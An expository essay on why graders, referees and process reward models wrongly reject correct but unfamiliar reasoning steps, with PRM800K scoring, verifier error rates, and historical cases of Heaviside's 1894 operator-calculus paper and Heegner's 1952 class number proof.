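# When checkers reject correct but unfamiliar reasoning steps

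## What it means to reject a correct step

A wrongful rejection happens when a checker marks a correct piece of reasoning wrong. Referees do this to papers, teachers to homework, commentators to moves in chess or Go, and language models to the mathematics they grade. Often the cause is a simple slip, such as a tired examiner misreading a minus sign. It is harder to catch a rejection that happens because the checker has seldom or never met the method and mistakes an unfamiliar step for a wrong one. These errors matter particularly to AI developers, who train systems on such verdicts, because a system may learn to avoid whatever its checker failed to recognise.

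A *checker* is any person, model or program that judges whether a step or a whole solution is correct. A *step* is one unit of a written argument, or one move in a game, which the checker judges given what came before it. One example is the school problem of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. Here are two ways to solve it.

| | By factoring | By averaging |
|---|---|---|
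| Step 1 | Call the numbers x and 10 − x. | The numbers average 5, so call them 5 + u and 5 − u. |
| Step 2 | Their product gives x² − 10x + 21 = 0. | Their product gives 25 − u² = 21. |
| Step 3 | The left side factors as (x − 3)(x − 7). | So u² = 4, and u is 2 or −2. |
| Step 4 | The numbers are 3 and 7. | The numbers are 7 and 3. |

A teacher who has only ever taught factoring may balk at 5 + u, not seeing where u came from or why the two numbers must be equally far from 5. They must be because, if two numbers add up to 10, one exceeds 5 by exactly as much as the other falls short of it. This is a *valid step*, meaning that it follows from the problem, whether or not the teacher sees why. For this teacher it is also an *unfamiliar step*, one that uses a technique rare or absent in what the checker has learned from. Unfamiliarity is different from difficulty. Averaging is arguably easier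 than factoring, since it doesn't require guessing the factors, while dividing one twelve-digit number by another is hard but familiar.

The teacher can mark this homework in two ways. The first is to put a tick or cross beside each line. This is a *step label*, which marks one step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and developers use such labels to train or guide a model. The second is to give an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer. Both columns would receive the reward. So would a pupil who assumes the numbers must be whole, looks for a factor pair of 21 and finds 3 and 7, although the problem never promised whole numbers. Lightman (2023), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk on research at OpenAI, made the same point with a toy solution of x² = 4 that reaches the right answer through some wrong steps. Step labels catch such errors,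 but they also make it possible for the checker to wrongly penalize 5 + u, which can't happen with an outcome reward.

### Four verdicts, and a trap in the vocabulary

A step is correct or it isn't, and the checker accepts it or doesn't.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | right verdict (true positive) | wrongful rejection (false negative) |
| Incorrect step | wrongful acceptance (false positive) | right verdict (true negative) |

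The same four boxes apply to whole solutions. The most relevant figure for wrongful rejection is the *acceptance rate on correct work*, the share of correct steps or solutions that a checker accepts, which most papers call the true positive rate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof mechanically. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs fully correct. The system flagged 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it accepted 41, or 73%. This rate combines rejections from all causes, so it doesn't separate those due to a bad translation into Lean from those due to an unfamiliar method.

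The word "positive" can mislead here because papers use it in opposite ways. The table treats correct work as the positive class, as do Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Researchers who treat the task as finding errors often do the reverse. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, count "contains error" as positive, and Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label a solution 1 if it contains a mistake. Under their convention, a wrongful rejection is a false positive.

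Barkallah and colleagues run their checker several times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. They note that false positives increase with the number of runs, meaning that the checker rejects more correct proofs. Readers going by the table above could misread this as the checker becoming more lenient. If a checker wrongly rejects a certain correct proof one time in ten, and its runs err independently, it will reject that proof 57% of the time under an eight-run rule.

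### Three complaints

A cross beside a step can stand for quite different objections:

- **The step is false.** A pupil goes from 25 − u² = 21 to u² = 46.
- **The solver has not justified the step.** The pupil who declared both numbers whole reached a true conclusion by an argument that doesn't support it.
- **The checker does not recognise the step.** The teacher sees 5 + u and has no idea what it is doing there.

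Falsehood and missing justification are faults in the work, while non-recognition is a fact about the checker. A step the checker doesn't recognize may be valid, false or badly argued. Wrongful rejections threaten new methods when the checker's only real reason for rejecting a valid step is that it is unfamiliar. If the solver left out an argument that the step needed, the rejection was fair, even if someone supplies the argument ten years later and the conclusion proves true.

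Written grading rules tend to cover only falsehood and missing justification. Jia and colleagues define an erroneous step as one whose conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that taught a small model to prove theorems, separates "critical errors", which break the logical chain, from "justification gaps", where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete or hand-wavy. When the grader finds a gap, it must assume the step's conclusion and check the rest of the proof. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the same two classes, and its prompt requires the grader to skip every later step that relies on a critical error.

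If the grader classes an unfamiliar step as a gap, it still reads the rest of the solution, but if it classes the step as a critical error, it also discards everything built on it. Neither class is meant for a method the grader doesn't recognise, so the grader must either accept such a step or label it a gap or a critical error.

There is some evidence that graders describe their failure to recognize a step as a missing justification. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that works on Olympiad problems by checking and revising its own drafts. It reports that the verifier sometimes flagged gaps that mathematicians would not count as gaps, and adds that a minor gap may not be well defined, since another reader could call it a concise argument. How much a solver must spell out depends on what the reader already knows,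 so a one-line appeal to a standard technique passes, while the same line about a new technique looks like a gap. Some cases will therefore remain arguable between missing justification and non-recognition.

Human graders can have a better option than judging a solution that needs knowledge they lack. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for people who grade proofs written by language models, tells them to accept every valid way of proving something, even if it differs from the reference solution. It also provides an "Out-of-Depth" box for solutions that need knowledge the grader lacks. Ticking it sends the solution to another judge, and the first judge need not give a verdict. A separate box covers solutions that are merely long and tedious. Unfamiliarity can still lead to rejection, because graders must mark a solution incorrect if it cites an "unpopular" theorem that a search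 does not immediately turn up. A theorem with a Wikipedia article may be cited.

Nie and colleagues instead allow rejection only for a substantial error. One part of their system proposes specific errors, and a second part classifies each as not real, minor or substantial. A checker under this rule at least has to name a fault, but it can still confirm one that isn't there. A model that cannot follow a method seems likely to make this mistake.

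### How PRM800K turned verdicts into scores

PRM800K, a data set that OpenAI built in 2023, shows how step verdicts become training material. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions for school students. People then marked the steps positive, negative or neutral, normally stopping at a solution's first mistake. The training set contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

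A step got a neutral label only if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it was easy to verify. A positive label also required progress towards the solution. All other steps were labelled negative. In an annotated example that OpenAI published with the data, the solver looks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first line restates the task and gets a 0 (neutral). The claim that 200,000 equals 2⁹ · 5⁴ gets a −1 (negative), because that product is 320,000.

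The "easy to verify" requirement can count against unfamiliar methods. Labelers were given about 30 seconds per step and were to mark a step bad if they needed pencil and paper to check it, or if it relied on a theorem too obscure for a quick search. A correct step could therefore receive the same −1 as the botched factorisation of 200,000. The rule is defensible if the aim is to get models to write reasoning that people can follow, which Lightman and colleagues list among the advantages of step labels. But it gives all three complaints the same label, so a model trained on those labels cannot tell them apart.

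The researchers showed labelers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. Labelers could also flag a step they did not know how to label, though OpenAI says they rarely did.

The researchers then trained a *process reward model* on the labels: a model that reads a solution and gives, after each step, a probability that the step is correct. They counted neutral steps as positive. The score of a solution with n steps is the product of the step probabilities,

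$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n,$$

which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. To answer a problem, they generated many solutions and picked the one with the highest score.

If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, a ten-step solution in which every step gets 0.98 scores about 0.82. If the model instead gives one of those steps 0.1 because it is valid but unfamiliar, the score falls to about 0.08. The other steps can't make up for this, since even nine perfect scores would only raise the product to 0.1. A solution that looks mildly doubtful at every step, with 0.8 for each, scores about 0.11 and ranks higher.

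Taking the minimum of the step scores instead of the product would not help the unusual solution either, which would score 0.1 against 0.8 for the doubtful rival. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules and found little difference, with 78.2% of test problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. The product also slightly favors short solutions over long ones, since twenty steps scored at 0.98 each multiply to 0.67.

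The paper's examples weakly suggest that the reward model did not give low scores to unfamiliar steps. On one trigonometry problem, the generator succeeded in only 0.1% of its attempts, but the reward model picked out a correct solution. However, the researchers say they cherry-picked these examples. The solution also combines known identities in an order that is hard to find, so it is better described as difficult than as unfamiliar.

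Human labels are expensive, so later teams often replaced them with labels made by having a model continue from each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) kept the product rule. They also trained a model on PRM800K and tested it on solutions whose errors were already known. It accepted about 95% of the fully correct solutions to grade-school problems and about 86% of the fully correct solutions to Olympiad-level problems. The rate of wrongful rejection was therefore nearly three times as high on the Olympiad-level problems, at about 14% compared with 5%. Harder problems involve both longer and stranger arguments, and we can't tell from these figures which caused the increase.

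### When rejecting is the better bet

Distrusting unfamiliar steps can be reasonable when most of them are wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 unfamiliar steps are valid. A checker that rejects all 100 without reading them is right 95% of the time. But it also rejects every valid step, and its overall accuracy would not show this. Nie and colleagues make the same point about research problems, where valid solutions are rare.

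Reading the steps helps less than one might expect. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a step is valid after the checker has seen some evidence E:

$$\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid E)}{P(\text{invalid}\mid E)} = \frac{5}{95}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{valid})}{P(E\mid \text{invalid})}.$$

The starting odds that the step is valid are 1 to 19, so the evidence must favour validity by more than 19 to 1 before the step is more likely valid than not. Suppose a reader finds 90% of valid steps convincing, but also 10% of invalid ones. If this reader is convinced, the evidence favours validity by 9 to 1, and the chance that the step is valid rises from 5% to 32%. Rejecting it is still more likely to be right. If a second, equally reliable reader is also convinced, the chance rises to 81%, but only if the two readers' errors are independent, and readers who trained on the same textbooks probably make similar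 errors.

How realistic is 5 in 100? In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an AI system on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The system's own checker passed 212 answers, and human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question as Erdős meant it. The odds against an answer were therefore about 2 to 1 if it only had to be technically correct, and about 14 to 1 if it also had to answer the question Erdős meant.

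Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, made about 3,800 attempts on open problems taken from research papers. Their system flagged 485 results as promising, and they estimate that 214 were solutions, or 5.6 per 100 attempts.

Those rates are for whole solutions, and nobody sorted them by how familiar the method was, so the 5% is only an illustration. The rate also depends heavily on which solutions are being checked. In PRM800K, only 14% of the solutions reached a correct answer, but 73% of the labelled steps were correct, and a checker that started from 73% would lean towards accepting steps. The rate also changes as solvers improve, so a checker that learned how often to expect errors from weak models will reject too many correct steps from strong ones.

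The 19-to-1 bar further assumes that both mistakes cost the same. If losing a valid step is ten times as bad as letting an invalid one through, evidence of 1.9 to 1 is enough. Nie and colleagues build this asymmetry in by capping the share of valid solutions that a checker may reject, and only then asking it to reject as many invalid ones as possible. They measure the benefit in reading time. If p is the share of valid candidates, r the share of invalid ones rejected and a the acceptance rate on correct work, experts must read

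$$1+\frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p\,a}$$

candidates for each valid one that reaches them. With p at 5% and no checker at all, that is 20. A checker that rejects 90% of the invalid candidates and keeps 90% of the valid ones brings it down to about 3, at the cost of one valid candidate in ten.

It is hard to keep wrongful rejections under a fixed cap. On problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, a single reading by the model gpt-oss-120b exceeded a 10% cap even though the valid examples were official solutions. Under a 5% cap, a vote over sixteen readings rejected 38% of the invalid solutions, while the two-part system that proposes specific errors and then tests them rejected 70%.

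All of these figures come from benchmarks where somebody already knew which solutions were valid. In open research, rejected solutions usually go unread. Zámečník and colleagues, for example, did not systematically review the outputs their system left unflagged, and they acknowledge that the screening may have missed useful results.

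## Heaviside's operator methods and the Royal Society referee, 1894

In 1894 the Royal Society of London rejected the third part of a paper by Oliver Heaviside (1850–1925), an English electrical theorist who had left school at 16, worked for a telegraph company for a few years and then studied electromagnetism at home. In it, Heaviside solved differential equations by treating differentiation as if it were a number. Mathematicians then spent about half a century working out when this is legitimate. They found that it often is, but under conditions that Heaviside mostly left unstated.

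### Algebra with d/dt

Suppose someone connects a one-volt battery, at time t = 0, to a coil with a resistance of one ohm and an inductance of one henry. The current y starts at zero and obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} + y = 1.$$

Heaviside wrote p for "take the rate of change", which turns the equation into (p + 1)y = 1. The 1 on the right is the battery's voltage, which is zero before the switch closes and one afterwards. He then divided by p + 1, as though p were an ordinary number, and expanded the result in powers of 1/p:

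$$y = \frac{1}{1+p}\,1 = \left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{p^3} - \cdots\right)1.$$

If p means "differentiate", then 1/p ought to mean "integrate from 0 to t". Integrating 1 once gives t, integrating it twice gives t²/2, and integrating it n times gives tⁿ/n!. So

$$y = t - \frac{t^2}{2!} + \frac{t^3}{3!} - \cdots = 1 - e^{-t}.$$

Ordinary calculus confirms the answer. The rate of change of 1 − e⁻ᵗ is e⁻ᵗ, the two add up to 1, and the current is zero at t = 0. The Dead Reckonings blog essay *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* (2007) works through several examples and solves the same circuit for any resistance and inductance.

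The same fraction can also be expanded as 1 − p + p² − …. A constant has no rate of change, so every term after the first is zero, leaving y = 1. This satisfies the equation but means the current is at full strength as soon as the switch closes. It is still a good approximation later, because e⁻ᵗ soon becomes negligible. Heaviside used both kinds of expansion, in powers of 1/p for early times and in powers of p for late ones.

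The method also assumes that p and 1/p cancel in either order. Integrating a rate of change from 0 to t gives y(t) − y(0), so in that order they cancel only if y starts at zero. If the current had started at 3, the correct answer would have been 1 + 2e⁻ᵗ, but the calculation above would still have produced 1 − e⁻ᵗ. Heaviside usually avoided this problem because his circuits were dead until he switched them on.

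### Differentiating half a time

Telegraph cables required something stranger. In a very long cable with resistance R and capacitance C per unit length, the voltage v at distance x obeys

$$\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2} = RC\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = RCp\,v.$$

If p is treated as a number, the voltage falls off along the cable as $e^{-x\sqrt{RCp}}$, and the current entering the cable from a one-volt battery is $\sqrt{C/R}\;p^{1/2}\,1$. But p stands for differentiation, so $p^{1/2}$ would mean differentiating half a time, which has no obvious meaning.

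Heaviside took the answer from a problem that Fourier's methods had already solved. The voltage spreads along such a cable as heat spreads along a rod, and the known solution makes the entering current $\sqrt{C/R}$ divided by $\sqrt{\pi t}$. Matching the two expressions gave him

$$p^{1/2}\,1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi t}},$$

which, according to Dead Reckonings, he declared to be true in general. A single example can't establish that. But the value is correct, and it agrees with the rule for whole powers. Integrating n times gives tⁿ/n!, and differentiating half a time is the case n = −½. The gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, makes (−½)! equal to √π, so the rule gives the same result. Heaviside later presented a derivation based on the gamma function.

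### Two series for one current

Heaviside, in *On Operators in Physical Mathematics. Part I*, which the Royal Society received in December 1892, covered fractional differentiation and the conversion of ascending series into descending ones. A descending series runs in powers of 1/t, which makes it suitable for late times. One of his cable problems involves I₀, a Bessel function (a type of function that often turns up in problems about waves and heat). With x proportional to time, the ascending series is

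$$e^{-x}I_0(x) = 1 - x + \frac{1\cdot 3}{(2!)^2}x^2 - \frac{1\cdot 3\cdot 5}{(3!)^2}x^3 + \cdots$$

and the descending one is

$$e^{-x}I_0(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi x}}\left[1 + \frac{1}{8x} + \frac{1^2\cdot 3^2}{2!\,(8x)^2} + \frac{1^2\cdot 3^2\cdot 5^2}{3!\,(8x)^3} + \cdots\right].$$

The descending series is far more useful at late times, even though the ascending series converges for every x and the descending one never does, because its terms shrink for a while and then grow without limit. At x = 4 the true value is 0.2070. Three terms of the divergent series give 0.2066, while three terms of the convergent series give 9, and the convergent series needs 25 terms to match that accuracy. Adding too many terms of the divergent series ruins the answer, since the ninth term in the brackets is the smallest, at about 0.00009, and the 25th is 1.7. Heaviside found by calculation that he should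 stop at the smallest term.

By 1894 such series had a respectable theory. Davison (2023), in *Divergent Series and Asymptotic Expansions, 1850-1900*, credits Stokes, Poincaré and Stieltjes with making them rigorous. Under Poincaré's 1886 definition, a series in powers of 1/x is *asymptotic* to a function if, as x grows, the error after any fixed number of terms becomes negligible compared with the last term kept. The full series doesn't need to have a sum.

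Heaviside's second instalment went further than this theory allowed. Heaviside, in *On operations in physical mathematics. Part 2*, set out to show how the two Bessel series "may be algebraically harmonized", using a formula he called the generalized exponential theorem. In modern notation it reads, for any r,

$$e^x = \sum_{n=-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{x^{n+r}}{(n+r)!}.$$

When r = 0, the terms with negative n vanish and the formula is the ordinary series for eˣ. When r = ½, the formula contains the powers $x^{1/2}$, $x^{3/2}$, $x^{-1/2}$, $x^{-3/2}$ and so on. The negative powers form a series that diverges for every x.

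The formula holds as an approximation for large x, but not as the exact equation that Heaviside wrote. For r = ½, the positive powers add up to slightly less than eˣ, and the negative powers form an asymptotic series for the difference. Differentiating any term gives the term before it, so the series appears to be its own derivative, as eˣ is. This doesn't prove the formula, because 5eˣ is also its own derivative, and differentiating a divergent series term by term needs justification.

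### Burnside's report

No referee had blocked the first two parts. The Royal Society had elected Heaviside a Fellow in 1891, and its *Proceedings* would then publish virtually anything a Fellow submitted, as the historian Bruce Hunt explains in *Physics Today* (2012). But pure mathematicians objected to how he handled divergent series, and the Society sent Part III to a referee, William Burnside, a mathematician now best known for his work on group theory.

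The Society's catalogue summarises Burnside's nine-page report in a few lines, under the title *Referee's report by William Burnside* (1894). Burnside criticised the mathematical method and did not recommend publication. He also wanted Heaviside to remove a reference to "Quaternian professors" because it might cause offence. Heaviside was mocking his opponents in a separate dispute, in which he defended vectors against quaternions, an older system for describing quantities in space. The catalogue mentions a Bessel function but doesn't identify the steps that Burnside faulted, so we can't tell from it whether he called them false or merely unproved.

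The Society's handling of the paper was untidy. In a letter of 5 September 1894, Heaviside complained that he had heard the paper had gone to the archives, that the committee had not read it because of an oversight, and that he should now withdraw it. He rejected the idea that it wasn't worth printing and said he would rather publish it elsewhere. A modified version appeared in 1899 in the second volume of his book *Electromagnetic Theory*.

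Three years before Burnside's report, the physicist J. J. Thomson also struggled with Heaviside's writing but reached the opposite verdict. He was reviewing a paper on forces and energy in the electromagnetic field. In *Referee's report by Joseph John Thomson* (1891), he called parts of it "quite unintelligible" but recommended it anyway, having found the parts he could follow "sound and suggestive". He evidently did not assume that a passage was wrong because he could not follow it. It may be easier to be this generous with a physics paper, whose conclusions experiments can test, than with a paper about a mathematical method.

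### Was the method new?

In a 1951 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, the mathematician J. L. B. Cooper attacked the popular story that Heaviside invented the operational calculus and British mathematicians rejected it because it lacked rigour. In *Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (1952), he argued that British and French mathematicians knew the calculus before Heaviside was born, and that the Royal Society did not reject Heaviside's paper for treating operators as symbols. Cooper knew the mathematics well; the obituary *Jacob Lionel Bakst Cooper, 1915-1979* describes him as one of Britain's leading analysts and notes that he wrote his doctoral thesis on Fourier integrals. But he was also a pure mathematician defending his own profession to an audience of colleagues.

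The dates support him. In France, Cauchy published on the analogy between powers and differences in 1827. In Britain, a school of mathematicians worked on what they called the calculus of operations. Koppelman tells its history in *The Calculus of Operations and the Rise of Abstract Algebra* (1971). The calculus started from the fact that repeated differentiation obeys the law of exponents. Differentiating m times and then n times is the same as differentiating m + n times, just as xᵐ times xⁿ is xᵐ⁺ⁿ. *Historical Note on Heaviside's Operational Method* (1938) names Boole, Graves and Murphy among those who used such methods long before Heaviside, and Boole published a treatise on differential equations in 1859. Burnside is therefore unlikely to have objected to (p + 1)y = 1.

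So Cooper seems to be right that the operators themselves weren't the obstacle. Hunt and Dead Reckonings both trace the trouble to the divergent series. But this doesn't rule out lack of rigour as a reason for the rejection, because an objection to how someone uses divergent series is an objection to rigour. Pure mathematicians at the end of the century also would not deal with Heaviside's version of the calculus because it was unrigorous, and the main attempts to repair it came only in the twentieth century. Cooper was explaining why the Society turned down one paper, and his explanation can be correct even if many of Burnside's colleagues disliked the whole approach.

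The *Historical Note* points out that Heaviside was also unaware of Liouville's work on fractional differentiation from the 1830s, because he lacked access to reference material. If he had cited it, a referee could have compared $p^{1/2}$ with Liouville's results as well as with a single cable.

### What later mathematicians repaired

One group of mathematicians and engineers, including Thomas Bromwich in Britain, Karl Willy Wagner in Germany and John Carson in the United States, justified the calculus with integrals. In Carson's version, p is an ordinary number and each function of time y(t) has a partner

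$$F(p) = p\int_0^\infty e^{-pt}\,y(t)\,dt.$$

Integration by parts shows that the partner of dy/dt is pF(p) − p·y(0). Differentiation is therefore multiplication by p when y starts at zero, and the term −p·y(0) is the correction when it doesn't. For the coil whose current starts at 3, the equation becomes (p + 1)F = 1 + 3p, which gives the correct 1 + 2e⁻ᵗ. The half-power can also be proved, since putting y = 1/√(πt) into the integral gives exactly $p^{1/2}$. The Laplace transform, which engineering students now learn in place of Heaviside's calculus, is the same integral without the p in front.

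*Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930), a paper from the Bell telephone system, credits Bromwich and Wagner with starting the work that put the calculus on a secure foundation. It adds that the asymptotic solutions still needed a clearer treatment, and with good reason. Heaviside's recipe for late times was to expand in rising powers of p, drop the whole powers and translate the fractional ones into powers of t. Suppose an engineer feeds an alternating voltage, sin t, into the long cable, with R = C to keep the formula short. The current is then

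$$\frac{p^{3/2}}{1+p^2}\,1 = \left(p^{3/2} - p^{7/2} + \cdots\right)1 = -\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,t^{3/2}} + \cdots,$$

which dies away to nothing. But an alternating voltage drives an alternating current for as long as it is on, and the true current settles down to sin(t + π/4). The recipe finds the small fading remainder and misses the steady current entirely. It fails because the expression on the left becomes infinite at p = i and p = −i. Each such point, or *pole*, adds its own part to the solution, and here those parts never fade. The recipe is only safe if the parts it leaves out die away faster than the terms it keeps.

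Whether the method works for cables and other continuous systems also depends on the poles. A pole with real part *a* contributes a term that grows like eᵃᵗ. *On the Heaviside operational calculus* (1940) treats a continuous system as the limit of systems made of separate pieces. It concludes that the usual method appears to be valid exactly when the real parts of all the poles stay below some fixed number. Otherwise, the instability of the approximating systems grows without limit.

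In 1950 the Polish mathematician Jan Mikusiński published a purely algebraic justification, which needs no integral over all time. He combined functions by convolution,

$$(f * g)(t) = \int_0^t f(t-u)\,g(u)\,du,$$

and treated this as a kind of multiplication. Two functions that aren't zero never have a product of zero, so it is possible to form fractions of functions, much as one forms fractions of whole numbers. Convolving a function with the constant 1 integrates it from 0 to t. That makes 1/p the constant function 1, and p its reciprocal. Heaviside's division by p + 1 is then an ordinary division of one element by another.

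Problems in the operational calculus helped to inspire Laurent Schwartz's theory of distributions, which covers the moment of switching. The voltage jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, and its rate of change is zero at every other moment, so ordinary calculus has no function for p·1. Schwartz's theory treats it as an impulse concentrated at t = 0. The theory also gives a meaning to $p^{3/2}\,1$, for which Carson's integral diverges near t = 0.

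### How far Burnside was right

Heaviside had a good case. Most of his answers were correct, and he checked them by substituting them back into the equations and by long numerical calculations. The theory of asymptotic series was eight years old, so a helpful referee could have pointed him to Poincaré and asked for a revision. The Society had also printed Parts I and II, which were in the same style, so it held Part III to a standard it had not applied to them.

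But checking an answer doesn't justify the method that produced it. Substitution shows that a solution fits one equation. It doesn't show that the solution is the right one, as y = 1 in the coil example illustrates, or that the same steps will work on the next problem. Part III was a paper about methods, yet Heaviside told readers who wanted a more formal treatment to look for one elsewhere or do it themselves. When mathematicians objected, he asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion. But his late-time recipe works for a battery and fails for an alternating voltage, and a reader needs to know which case is which. Heaviside could often tell from his feel for the physics, but he couldn't turn that feel into a rule for readers.

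The rejection was mostly fair as a finding that justification was missing. Of the three complaints a checker can have, that one best fits the generalized exponential theorem and the late-time series. Calling the results false would have been wrong for most of them. Marking $p^{1/2}$ as an error would have been closer to a wrongful rejection, since the theory of fractional derivatives had been in print for some sixty years, though Heaviside hadn't pointed to it. Printing Part III as a set of unproved rules, with the numerical checks beside them, would probably have been better than rejecting it. Even a referee who knew everything then known about divergent series could not have found a complete argument in Heaviside's work. Kurt Heegner's 1952 proof, by contrast, turned out to need little repair, though number theorists long disbelieved it.

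## Heegner's proof of the class number one theorem, 1952 to 1969

Kurt Heegner (1893–1965) was a German electronics engineer and mathematician who never held a university post. In *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952), he proved that unique factorisation holds in exactly nine number systems of a certain kind, which settled a question going back to Gauss. Most number theorists who knew of the proof believed it was wrong until the late 1960s, when, after Heegner's death, several of them checked it and found it essentially right.

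### The nine fields

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, apart from the order. This can fail in larger number systems. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole,

$$6 = 2\times 3 = (1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5}),$$

and none of these four factors breaks down any further. To see why, give each number a + b√−5 the size a² + 5b². Sizes multiply when numbers do. The four factors have sizes 4, 9, 6 and 6, so breaking one down would require a number of size 2 or 3, and a² + 5b² never equals 2 or 3.

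An *imaginary quadratic field* consists of all numbers r + s√−d, where r and s are fractions and d is a fixed positive whole number that no square above 1 divides. Each field has its own integers. For d = 5 they are the numbers a + b√−5, while for some other d they include halves such as (1 + √−163)/2. The field's *class number* measures how badly unique factorisation fails among its integers. It is 1 when factorisation is unique, and 2 when d = 5. The class number one problem asks for every d that gives class number 1. The answer is

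$$d = 1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 7,\ 11,\ 19,\ 43,\ 67,\ 163.$$

The last field accounts for an old curiosity, that x² + x + 41 is prime for every x from 0 to 39, as Goldfeld (1985), in *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields*, explains. (163 is 4 × 41 − 1.)

Gauss conjectured in 1801 that his tables of fields with small class numbers were complete. In 1934 Heilbronn and Linfoot proved that at most one field was missing from the list of nine with class number one. But their method gave no upper bound on d for a tenth field, so no finite search could rule one out.

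### Heegner's route

Heegner used *modular functions*, which have so many symmetries that their values at certain points are unusually simple. The best known is j, which assigns a number to every lattice, or regular grid of points in the plane. Rotating or rescaling the grid doesn't change j. The integers of an imaginary quadratic field form a grid in the complex plane, so each field has a value of j, and different fields have different values. By a nineteenth-century theorem, this value solves a polynomial equation whose degree is the class number, with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. If the class number is 1, j is a whole number. For d = 163 it is −640320³.

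That isn't enough to exclude a tenth field, which would have its own whole-number j, so Heegner needed a second condition. Kezuka (2012), in *The Class Number Problem*, presents a version of the argument by Harold Stark, an American number theorist. Elementary methods deal with d = 1, 2 and 7, and show that in every other case d is a prime p that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 8.

For p above 3, the coarser grid of numbers a + b√−p, without the halves, has class number 3, so certain quantities attached to it solve cubic equations. One of them is t = 2/f(√−p)², where f is a relative of j that Heinrich Weber had studied in his textbook *Algebra*. So there are whole numbers a, b and c with

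$$t^3 + at^2 + bt + c = 0.$$

The fourth power of t also solves a cubic,

$$x^3 - \gamma x - 16 = 0,$$

where γ is the cube root of the field's j and is again a whole number. These two facts constrain each other. Moving the even powers of t in the first equation to one side and squaring gives a cubic for t², and repeating this gives a cubic for t⁴. Its coefficients must match those of the second equation. This makes c either 2 or −2, and replacing t by −t lets us choose 2. The other coefficients then give

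$$2(b^2-4a) = (2b-a^2)^2, \qquad \gamma = -(b^2-4a)^2 - 8(2b-a^2).$$

The first of these forces a and b to be even. Writing X = −a/2 and Y = (b − a²)/2 turns it into

$$Y^2 = 2X(X^3+1).$$

This equation has exactly six solutions in whole numbers. Kezuka proves this with fairly elementary methods, one of which goes back to Euler. Each solution gives a value of γ that belongs to a field already on the list.

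| X | Y | γ | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −32 | 11 |
| −1 | 0 | −96 | 19 |
| 2 | −6 | −960 | 43 |
| 1 | 2 | −5,280 | 67 |
| 2 | 6 | −640,320 | 163 |

In the last row, a = −4 and b = 28, so γ = −800² − 8 × 40 = −640,320. Since j identifies the field, there cannot be a tenth field.

### A forgotten theory

The theorems of 1934 came from analysis, in particular the study of infinite series related to the Riemann hypothesis. Heegner instead took his tools from Weber's *Algebra* and the even older work of Felix Klein. Bryan Birch, a British number theorist who helped to rehabilitate the proof, recalls in *Heegner Points* (2004) that modular functions had gone so far out of fashion that for half a century most mathematicians hardly knew the theory had existed. In 1966, Weber's was still the best book he could find on the arithmetic of these functions.

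According to Birch, Weber's unfamiliar language makes his arguments seem more complicated than they are, and until the mid-1960s class field theory, a standard part of number theory, was much more forbidding. But Heegner didn't make the old material easy to learn. He wrote tersely, in sophisticated German, and used obsolete terms such as *äquiharmonisch* for a property that later mathematicians describe differently.

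He also relied on the theory more heavily than anyone before him. Samuel Patterson, who wrote a second review of Heegner's paper for the reviewing journal *Zentralblatt* in 2011, calls it the first to make full use of this part of Weber's theory to solve an open problem about numbers. Readers could confirm earlier authors' conclusions by other means, but Heegner's readers had to decide whether they trusted the theory itself.

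### From disbelief to acceptance

*Mathematische Zeitschrift* published Heegner's paper, so his trouble was with its readers. In the original *Zentralblatt* review, in 1954, Bruno Schoeneberg summarised the theorem and added that he found the proofs unintelligible in several places. This was a fair way to report that he couldn't follow the argument, since he didn't claim that Heegner was wrong. Morgan Ward reported the theorem as proved in *Mathematical Reviews* and raised no objection in the passage that Goldfeld quotes. Patterson concludes in his review that neither man made much effort to follow the details.

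By 1963 mathematicians were judging the proof more harshly. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls finding the paper that year while writing his doctoral thesis. Mathematicians at a conference in Boulder, which he did not attend, had just reaffirmed that Heegner was wrong. He calls this fortunate for himself, if not for mathematics, because he could still get his degree for work on the supposed tenth field. When Birch first saw the paper in 1966, he too had heard that it was wrong. Neither mentions a written refutation. Stark believes his own 1967 paper gave the first outline since Heegner's of what the proof involved.

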